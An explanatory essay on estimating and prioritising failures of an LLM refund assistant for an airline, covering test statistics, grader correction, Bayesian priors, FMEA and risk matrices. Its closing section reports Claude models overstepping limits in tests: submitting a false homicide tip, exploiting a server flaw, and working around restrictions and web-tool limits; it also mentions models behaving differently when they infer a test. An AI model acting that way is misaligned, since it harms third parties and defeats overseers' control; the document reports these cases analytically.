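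Human judgements of difficulty predicted failure to some extent, since accuracy fell as items got harder. But at almost every difficulty level, the models failed too often to be relied on. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level. Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than the raw models, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided fewer questions. Models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

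The title overstates the decline, because much of what counted as avoidance in the raw models was unintelligible as an answer rather than cautious. The study also covers no reasoning models and no models newer than 2023. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from later models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they picked the examples by hand, so these can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

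Part of this no longer holds for current models. The best ones get nearly all the easy prompts in Humanity's First Exam right, and Google's latest models seldom guess, which reverses the loss of avoidance. The remaining failures on easy tasks are mostly in visual ones, so the airline could send photographed certificates to staff.

Referral also depends on how well the people who receive the cases spot errors. When Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge whether model outputs were correct, the participants often accepted wrong ones, even on items they recognised as hard. They were reliable only on easy additions and many anagrams, where answers are easy to check. Most participants were not experts, so airline staff who know the fare rules should do better, especially if the screen shows the relevant rule and booking beside the proposed decision. The airline can measure how well they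 do by slipping decisions with known errors into the queue and counting how many the staff catch.

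## From test results to a failure rate in use

The airline also needs to know how many failures to expect in total. Suppose it tries 1,000 test requests and ten fail. It might conclude that 1% of live requests will fail, or 1,000 a month, but this conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The test requests have the same mix as the requests that customers send, which is the operational profile.
2. The component under test is the one that customers use.
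3. The sample is large enough.
4. The grader's verdicts are right.
5. The component behaves the same way in a test as in use.

### The mix of requests

Test sets often contain similar numbers of each kind of request, because this makes weak spots easier to find. Suppose half of the airline's tests are group bookings, where the assistant fails 20% of the time, and half are single bookings, where it fails 2% of the time. The test reports a failure rate of 11%. To estimate the rate in use, the airline has to weight each kind by how often customers send it:

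failure rate in use = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of live requests of kind i, and fᵢ is the failure rate on that kind. If a tenth of live requests are group bookings, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

To build a profile, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, recommend collecting usage logs, assigning each task to a category, counting the categories, and updating the shares as new logs arrive. Their test results show how much the mix can matter. GPT-4o answered 91% of yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly, but only 55% of questions from school reading exams. If exam questions made up 10% of its work, it would fail 13% of the time, and if they made up 90%, it would fail 41% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the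 same change raises the failure rate only from 11% to 15%. (The 55% looks suspicious. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82% on the same exam, and the paper's own discussion ranks GPT-4o above it there.)

Before launch, the airline has no logs, so it can use old emails and call records, though people may write differently to a chatbot. After launch, it can draw its tests at random from live requests, which reproduces the mix without categories. But a random sample contains few requests of the rarer kinds. If the airline is worried about infant tickets, it should test extra requests about them and then give those requests their true weight in the formula.

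### The component that customers use

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, settings, documents, tools and filters. A tester who calls the model directly leaves out some of these, and would have missed the routing error that affected Claude in 2025. The airline should therefore send its tests by the same route as customers' messages and record the version of everything involved. When any part changes, the old results become weaker evidence, to a degree that depends on the change.

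Suppose the airline edits the prompt each time a test fails, until all 1,000 tests pass. The final clean run is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle live requests, because the airline has fitted the prompt to those tests. It needs fresh tests to find out how the repaired assistant performs.

### What a clean test can show

Failure C, the refund paid on the wrong booking, may be so rare that a test contains no cases. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

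(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%, which would still allow 300 wrong payments a month. The airline needs about 30,000 clean tests to bound the rate at one in 10,000, and more if some tests fail.

| Failures seen | Tests needed to bound the rate at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
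| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

The bound means that if the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would have been less than 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. To get a probability for the rate itself, the airline needs a Bayesian model, which combines the test results with what the airline believed about the rate beforehand.

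Requiring 30,000 tests without a failure can also reject assistants that fail less often than the permitted rate. An assistant that fails once in 20,000 requests, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of passing. One that fails once in 100,000 would have a 74% chance. If the airline wants to avoid rejecting good assistants, it should plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

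### Many runs of the same prompts

It is much easier to run 1,000 prompts 30 times each than to collect 30,000 different requests. But runs of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so each extra run adds less information than a new prompt. If the correlation between two runs of the same prompt is ρ, and each prompt gets m runs, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise average is:

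effective number = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 runs give about as much information as 30,000 / 15.5, or about 1,900, independent tests. Rerunning the airline's same 1,000 prompts without limit would raise this to only 2,000. If none of the 30,000 runs failed, a rough upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/1,900, or 0.16%, about 16 times the bound from 30,000 separate requests.

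The correlation ρ depends on how failures are spread across prompts. For the invented assistant Erratic, which fails at random, ρ is 0 and every run counts in full. For Steady, which always fails on the same requests, ρ is 1 and repeating a request adds no information. The airline can estimate ρ from its own results by dividing the variance of the success rate across prompts by the total variance. But if it has seen no failures, it can't estimate ρ this way, and the cautious choice is to count prompts instead of runs.

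Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tests few prompts many times each. The method, APST, is named after a practice in electronics, where engineers use heat or vibration to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater took about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five in each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy, and gave them to four models. Each prompt ran up to 100 times at temperature zero and fewer times at higher temperatures. GPT-4o mini labelled the outputs.

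In a conventional test with three runs per prompt, two small models had almost the same safety score, 0.978 for Gemma 3N and 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B. With 100 runs, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that tests with few runs can substantially understate the risk.

The number of runs cannot explain the difference, because three runs and 100 runs of the same prompts have the same expected failure rate. More runs only make the estimate more precise. Under the conventional scoring rule, Gemma's results from 100 runs give a score of about 0.88, well below 0.978, so the two tests must differ in something other than the number of runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, also reports failure rates from three runs per prompt. Three models failed 7% to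 11% of the time and the fourth about 32%, so three runs were enough to reveal frequent failures.

Extra runs do help to find prompts that fail occasionally, which explains why fewer prompts had a perfect record in the longer test.

Broadwater also multiplies the failure rates by a volume of requests, which gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests for Gemma. That figure would hold only for users who sent this mix of prompts, many of which ask for something harmful. Its precision is also limited. If ρ were 0.5, each model's 9,000 runs would provide as much information as about 180 independent tests, and the margin of error on Gemma's 19.5% would be about six percentage points.

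### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose the true rate of some failure is 0.1%, and a model grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are failures, and the grader catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. The airline would see 1,089 flags, 92% of them false, and report a failure rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

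Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978 and was first used for medical screening tests. They count correct answers, but the same formula works for failures:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true failure rate. In practice, the airline has to estimate the grader's two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also graded. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this sample. Grading more outputs by machine does not reduce that uncertainty.

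For common failures, a modest calibration set can be enough. Lee and colleagues consider a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If this grader marks 30% of answers correct, about 200 human-graded examples give an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

For rare failures, the correction is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the airline estimated the false-flag rate at 0.9% when it was really 1%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.21%, twice the true rate. If it estimated 1.1%, the corrected failure rate would be negative. To measure the false-flag rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to grade about 38,000 good outputs.

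A published use of the correction shows how far a typical calibration set falls short of this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and checked it on 164 pairs that already had reference labels. The grader correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The three errors on dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-flag rate from about 1% to 9%. A range that wide may be acceptable when similar pairs are common, but it would be useless for finding one wrong payment in 10,000.

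The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the calibration set as on the outputs it is used for. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when someone calibrates a grader on one model's answers and uses it to compare two models. The main diagnostic is Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The correction divides by J, so a weak grader magnifies every error.

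On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one biology comparison, the shared calibration gave high confidence that the less accurate model was better. In simulations with a weak grader, correction made the comparison worse when J differed enough between the models. An airline that changes its model should therefore recheck the grader on the new model's replies.

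A high J is not enough either. The grader in the airline's example has a J of 0.89, far higher than those in Fiedler's biology test, and it still overstated the failure rate elevenfold. When failures are rare, the raw count is a useful estimate of the failure rate only if the false-flag rate is well below that rate.

### Human audits and changing criteria

The airline can avoid much of this problem by having staff read all 1,089 flagged outputs. They would find the 90 real failures without needing to know the false-flag rate. The ten failures that the grader missed are among the 98,911 unflagged outputs. If staff audited a random sample of 3,000 of these, they would most likely find no failures, and by the 3/n rule could conclude only that the grader missed fewer than about 100. The airline could then say that between 90 and 190 of the 100,000 outputs were failures, which is much better than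 reporting 1,089.

Another method, PPI++, estimates the failure rate from a random sample that people have graded, and uses the model grader's verdicts on a larger set to make the estimate more precise. Fiedler found it steadier than the 1978 formula when the grader was weak. Lee and colleagues object that such methods can be biased if the human-graded sample has a different mix from the outputs being measured, while the formula still works if the grader's error rates stay the same. Both points are right, and the airline can use PPI++ and avoid this bias by drawing its human-graded sample at random from the outputs it wants to measure.

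Reading outputs also leads people to revise the criteria they are using to grade them. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). The airline's staff might decide after 200 replies that a correct refusal is still a failure if it doesn't tell the customer how to appeal. The first 200 verdicts then follow a different rule from the rest, so staff have to grade those replies again before adding up the results.

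The choice of criteria can matter more than any statistical correction. Broadwater calculated failure rates at temperature zero under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal of a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS under the narrowest definition of failure, 11 times as often under the middle one, and 2.5 times as often under the broadest. A model graded the 72,620 outputs, and Broadwater reviewed only 100 of them by hand.

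### Behaviour in a test and in use

A model's output depends on everything in its prompt, including signs of a test, such as a booking with the name "John Smith", a round price and a perfectly typed message. These details can shift the output probabilities even if the model does nothing like recognising a test. A more capable model may also infer that it is being tested and follow the rules more carefully than usual. In either case, the test measures behaviour that customers won't see.

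More tests of the same kind would not help. The airline can make its tests more realistic by using real requests, with personal details replaced by believable ones. It can also run the assistant in shadow mode, where the assistant processes live requests but staff make the decisions. If the assistant fails 1% of the time on tests and 3% in shadow mode, at least one premise is wrong. Shadow mode does not test how the assistant responds when customers argue with its replies, because customers never see them. A small launch, covering perhaps 1% of customers, would test this.

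### Combining test results with earlier beliefs

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest kind of prior acts like earlier tests with *a* failures and *b* successes. After *n* more tests without a failure, the expected failure rate is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The choice of prior has little effect when failures are common, but it can greatly change the estimate when they are rare. Suppose the airline sees no failures in 1,000 tests. With a = 1 and b = 1, which treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the expected rate is about one in 1,000. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, it is about one in 10,000. The estimates differ by a factor of ten even though the first prior has the weight of only two tests and the second has the weight of one.

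Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a group led from the University of Warwick, deal with this by using a range of priors and reporting the range of answers. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. If a and b can each be anything from 1 to 3, the estimated chance of heads runs from 0.29 to 0.43. (The preprint gives a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which appears to be a mistake.)

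Their model is also hierarchical. It groups related kinds of task into a domain, and lets results on one kind inform the estimate for another. If the domain has an average success rate μ, and ν measures how alike its kinds of task are, the estimated success rate for a kind with C successes in N tests is:

estimate = (C + μν) / (N + ν)

Suppose μ is 95% and ν is 40. If the assistant handled eight of ten infant tickets correctly, the estimate is (8 + 38) / 50 = 92%, compared with the observed 80%. After 800 successes in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 81%, because the larger sample outweighs the group average. Using the group average makes estimates from small samples more stable, but it can also hide a serious weakness. If Steady failed on all ten group bookings in a test, the formula would still give an estimated success rate of 76%. The full model also estimates μ and ν from the data, so its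 estimate would fall further, but the airline should still look at the raw results for each kind of request.

In this model, reliability is the chance that the next n tasks all succeed under a stated operational profile. For a known success rate θ, that chance is θⁿ.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the hierarchical model on four LLMs and four benchmarks, two on coding and two on reading. They had no usage data, so they based the profile on the size of each benchmark, which they acknowledge would be unsuitable for a real deployment. They also ran simulations in which they knew the true answer. With 1,900 simulated tests and the true profile, a much simpler model that treated each kind of task separately was off by 0.8 percentage points. The hierarchical model was off by 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on the prior. Its estimates there reflected uncertainty better but were not clearly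 more accurate. In the simulation with 19,000 tests, some of its reported medians lie below the lower end of their 90% intervals, which is impossible, so those results need checking.

The model assumes that the outcome of each task doesn't depend on earlier ones. Messages within one conversation break this assumption. The airline could still use the model if it counted a whole conversation as one task.

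### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Even when a test has no failures, the model's probabilities can show which requests came closest to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use token probabilities or repeated runs to estimate the chance that each test request would produce a given bad output, even if it did not do so in the test. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests to a larger number of requests.

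The extrapolation relies on a pattern from the statistics of extreme values. If p is the failure probability of the riskiest request in a sample, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the sample grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of failing and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of about 0.56% for the riskiest of 10,000.

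| Number of requests | −ln p | Chance that the riskiest request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Most of the experiments simulate people seeking instructions for making dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

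In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They looked for prompts that would make the model choose a harmful option in multiple-choice questions, such as one that increased its own power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler curve. Forecasts are most needed when no prompt in the sample has yet made the model favour the harmful option, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

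For the refund assistant, the main difficulty would be measuring small probabilities. A wrong payment can result from many sequences of lookups and reasoning, so no single token probability gives its probability, and finding a 0.01% chance by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs of one request. The forecast also assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the sample. If the airline introduces a new kind of ticket that the assistant always mishandles, the old sample will contain no sign of the problem. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the mix, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in volume. Such forecasts are useful for choosing which requests to investigate, but they don't replace the 3/n bound, which needs no assumption about the shape of the curve.

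### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers had a version of this debate long before language models. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Safety-critical aircraft systems had targets of around one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would need more than 11 years to accumulate that many hours, and a test with no failures would have to run about three times as long to be convincing.

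Butler and Finelli also considered running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote. If each program failed once in 10,000 cases and the failures were independent, any two would fail together once in 100 million cases. But programmers tend to find the same cases difficult, so their programs' failures may not be independent, and confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as confirming the reliability itself.

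Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian reasoning. If someone starts with no strong belief and a system runs for some time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for the same time again. For separate requests, with every failure rate equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m succeed after n clean tests is:

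(n + 1) / (n + 1 + m)

After 30,000 clean tests, the airline should give the assistant about a 23% chance of getting through the next month's 100,000 requests without that failure. It could be much more confident only if it had been fairly confident before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini examined other grounds for confidence, such as good development practice and experience with similar systems, and judged them too weak to support a claim of a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

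The same logic applies to testing language models, though the cost differs. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. At Broadwater's prices for small models and short prompts, running and grading that many would cost only about $250, though an agent with a larger model would cost far more. The obstacles are finding three million realistic, distinct requests and a grader that almost never flags a good response as a failure. The airline could use live requests instead, but at 100,000 a month it would need 30 months, and the provider may retire or change the model before then.

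### Evidence from outside the model

An airline that needs a very low rate of wrong payments can get further by adding a conventional program that compares each payment with the booking before the money leaves. A customer's money then goes astray only if the assistant proposes a wrong payment and the program also lets it through:

rate of wrong payments = rate of wrong proposals × share of them that the program misses

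The airline can measure the second factor without waiting for rare events, because it can create wrong payments on purpose. If the program blocks all of 300 varied examples, the 3/n rule bounds its miss rate at 1%. Together with a bound of one in 10,000 on the assistant's own rate, this gives a bound of one in a million from 30,300 tests instead of three million. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

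The 300 examples have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes. If the booking system lists the wrong card, the assistant and the program will both accept it. Invented examples that only swap booking references will never reveal this problem. Butler and Finelli's warning about shared failures applies to this case too. The airline can reduce the risk by studying the wrong proposals that the program blocks in live use, and by later reconciling payments against a separate record.

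A restriction in the software can remove some failures. If the payment tool can pay only the card used for the logged-in customer's booking, the assistant cannot send money to a stranger by confusing K7Q2 with K7O2. Evidence that the restriction works comes from inspecting and testing a short program, which behaves much more predictably than a language model. Replit took a similar approach when it separated its test and live databases.

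Failure B, the wrongful refusal, has no such safeguard, because a program that could decide every claim correctly would make the assistant's judgement unnecessary. People have to grade a sample of decisions so that the airline can estimate how often the failure happens, but the sample can be fairly small if the failure is common. If the true rate is 1%, correctly grading about 1,500 randomly chosen live decisions would give an estimate accurate to within half a percentage point.

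## From failure rates to risk priorities

Knowing how often the refund assistant fails does not tell the airline which failure to fix first. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which draws many of its examples from nuclear power, gives a widely used definition of risk. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario s therefore has a probability p and an amount of damage x, and the risk is the whole list:

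R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

With 100,000 requests a month and some invented costs, the airline's list looks like this.

| Failure | Failure rate | Failures a month | Cost of each | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a badly formatted reply | 2% | 2,000 | $1 | $2,000 |
| B, a refusal of a refund that was due | 0.3% | 300 | $80 | $24,000 |
| C, money sent on the wrong booking | 0.01% | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

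The expected loss is the number of requests times the failure rate times the cost of each failure. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook page, likewise multiplies probability by damage for a single scenario. By this measure C ranks first, although it is by far the rarest.

Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. Suppose the airline also had a 1% chance each month of a fault that would cost $5 million. The expected monthly loss from that fault would be $50,000, the same as C's. But the airline can budget for ten wrong payments a month, while a single $5 million loss might ruin it.

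They prefer a curve that shows the chance of losing at least a given amount. If no request fails in two ways at once, a single request has a 2.31% chance of costing the airline $1 or more, a 0.31% chance of costing $80 or more, and a 0.01% chance of costing $5,000 or more.

They also answer the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete. The analyst adds a category called "other" and estimates its probability, always with at least the evidence that nothing in the category has happened yet. If the airline handled 1.2 million requests in a year without an unforeseen kind of failure, the rate of such failures is probably below one in 400,000, or three a year. This estimate doesn't cover how bad the failures would be, and it holds only if the airline would have noticed them.

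The costs in the table also depend on whose losses the airline counts. The $80 for a wrongful refusal is the airline's own average cost for complaints, staff time and the occasional lawsuit. If each customer loses $240 and the airline counts that instead, B costs $72,000 a month, more than C. If the airline counted only refunds paid, it would record B as a saving.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

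Engineers often rank failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which does not require money values. The method originated in the US military in the late 1940s. A team lists the ways a system can fail, with their causes and effects, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number.

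| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 150 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |

B now comes first, with twice C's number, partly because detectability adds information that the expected loss leaves out. A wrongful refusal is hard to spot without applying the fare rules, so B scores 6 for detectability. C scores 4 because the team assumed that the airline regularly compares payments with bookings. If it didn't, C might score 9, and its number would rise to 162, ahead of B.

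But B would rank first even without detectability, since severity times occurrence is 25 for B and 18 for C. This is because the scales compress differences in cost and frequency. C costs 5,000 times as much as A, but its severity score is only 4.5 times as high. Each additional point of severity here represents roughly a threefold rise in cost, and each additional point of occurrence represents somewhat more than a doubling in frequency.

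Scores like these behave like logarithms, so adding them corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. Adding severity and occurrence gives 10 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C, which puts C back in first place but leaves A and B tied. Multiplying the scores isn't a meaningful calculation. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, makes the same objection to an example in guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. The numbers there imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one, but the scores only rank events and don't measure how much riskier one is than another.

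Very different problems can also get the same risk priority number. A catastrophic but very rare failure with scores of 10, 1 and 6 gets 60, and so does a trivial one that happens constantly, with scores of 2, 10 and 3. In 2019, the FMEA handbook shared by American and German carmakers replaced the number with a table that puts severity first. The rest of the method is still useful to the airline, particularly asking how each failure would be detected.

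### Risk matrices

A risk matrix assigns a rating to each combination of likelihood and severity. Suppose the airline draws this one.

| | Under $10 | $10 to $1,000 | Over $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 1% of requests** | Medium | High | High |
| **0.1% to 1%** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Under 0.1%** | Low | Low | Medium |

Failures A, B and C are all rated Medium, although C's expected loss is 25 times A's. A failure that happened in 0.09% of requests and cost $900 each time would be rated Low, yet it would cost $81,000 a month, more than any of the three.

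Other risk matrices share these faults. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who uses matrices, summarises the main points of the risk analyst Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to very different risks, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the more likely risks are less severe. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, points out that this pattern is common because many situations mix frequent small problems with rare large ones. The airline's three failures fit this pattern.

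A matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each scale at 0.5. It rates a risk Low if both values are in the lower half and Medium if only one is. Now suppose the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is rated Low, and the product of its likelihood and severity is 0.14. A risk with 0.70 on one scale and 0.05 on the other is rated Medium, but its product is only 0.035. Under this constraint, every Low risk has a product of at least 0.125 and every Medium risk has a smaller one, so the matrix ranks every pair of a Low and a Medium risk wrongly, while random ranking would get half of them right on average.

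Talbot accepts that risk matrices can mislead, especially when the people using them are inexperienced or have an agenda. Talbot still defends them because they produce timely results in a workshop and present complicated information compactly. These advantages matter most before launch, when the airline has no failure rates and has to rely on what its refund staff and engineers expect. Agreeing on a cell in the matrix also makes the staff and engineers state their assumptions.

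Rough numbers would serve the same purpose, though. If the staff can agree that a failure will happen in less than 0.1% of requests and cost over $1,000, they can usually also say whether they mean $2,000 or $200,000. Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes qualitative assessments, which tend to produce adjectives, from quantitative analysis, which computes probabilities and consequences and can report the whole range of outcomes. An estimate such as "between 1 and 100 a month" shows the airline's uncertainty, which the word "Medium" hides, and test results can later narrow the range. A matrix is reasonable for a first sorting of 50 possible failures, but not for deciding between the top three.

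### When the rate itself is uncertain

The ranking by expected loss treats C's rate of 0.01% as known. Suppose that rate was a guess, and the only evidence is a test of 3,000 requests with no wrong payments. The upper bound on the rate is then 0.1%, which is three divided by the number of clean tests. At that rate there would be 100 wrong payments a month and a loss of $500,000, ten times the figure in the table and more than 20 times B's loss.

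Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for how often something happens over repeated trials, and "probability" for a degree of belief. C has some true frequency, and the airline has a range of beliefs about what it is. The average of those beliefs depends heavily on the airline's prior. The two Bayesian priors whose estimates differed tenfold after 1,000 clean tests still give estimates that differ tenfold after 3,000. C's expected loss is about $167,000 a month under one prior and about $17,000 under the other. B's is $24,000, so the evidence doesn't settle whether B or C should rank higher.

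More testing of C could settle it. About 30,000 tests without a failure would bring the upper bound down to $50,000 a month, and 62,500 would bring it down to B's level. But the airline should pay for those tests only if the results could change what it does. The tests might be worth it if the only remedy were to have staff approve every payment. At $5 per approval, checking 70,000 payments would cost $350,000 a month, which makes sense if C costs $500,000 a month but not if it costs $50,000. But if a short program can compare each payment with its booking for $1,000 a month, the airline should install it in either case.

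### Hard limits on severe failures

Expected loss lets the airline trade one failure against another. Some failures may be too serious for that, and Rabanser and colleagues make this argument when they leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They calculate a separate safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity of the breaches)

A low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. According to the paper, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% should not get a high score just because the harm is rare. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, that harm would lower the total by only 0.0025.

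Rabanser and colleagues' own safety score has the same weakness. The agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and an agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks scores the same, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. They attribute this multiplication to Kaplan and Garrick, who warned against it. But the practical advice from Rabanser and colleagues doesn't depend on the formula. They recommend reporting safety separately and treating it as a hard constraint, so that good performance elsewhere can't compensate for severe breaches.

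IMDA's Starter Kit similarly recommends "hard gates" for outputs linked to severe or irreversible harm, where even a low frequency is unacceptable. For illegal content and topics such as self-harm, it permits no failures on a benchmark. One of its case studies describes a testing service for Singapore's government chatbots. The service's default pass mark is 95% safe responses, but even a single failure on a high-stakes question calls for an investigation.

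Meeting a limit of zero means only that the developer has dealt with the known cases. IMDA warns that rare cases may still get through.

A zero limit can also do harm if the alternative is worse. Suppose the airline's clerks send one refund in 2,000 to the wrong person. Rejecting an assistant that does so once in 10,000 requests would leave more customers without their money. IMDA suggests human performance as one possible standard for cases with no obvious absolute limit.

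The airline can enforce its strictest limits, such as which card the payment tool can pay, in ordinary software. Such rules can't prevent wrongful refusals, but the airline could require their rate to be no higher than the clerks' rate on the same claims.

IMDA advises setting these limits before testing, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results. It allows changes afterwards if the evidence supports them and someone documents the reasons. A limit might become stricter because the failures were worse than expected, or looser because a later safeguard catches them.

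### Why detection time matters

Kaplan and Garrick count simple awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner is less dangerous to a driver who knows it is there. A 2026 incident shows the danger of learning about a hazard late.

In an automated test on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a tip form reporting an invented sighting near the scene. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions banned logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

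The tip went to spam, so investigators never saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour and three others: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

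The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The false tip seems different, because the instructions didn't ban submitting forms and so Claude had no restriction to work around. Few people listing the risks of a web-browsing test would have thought of a false murder tip, so it belongs in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. The impact was low partly because of the spam filter. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have spent days on it before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

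Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes a longer delay, in which the company did not identify a January 2026 incident until August.

A delay in noticing a fault is most expensive when the fault repeats. Suppose an update to the refund assistant raises wrong payments from 10 to 100 a month. The extra 90 cost the airline $450,000 a month, or $15,000 a day. It loses about $15,000 if it notices within a day, but about $1.1 million if it takes 72 days.

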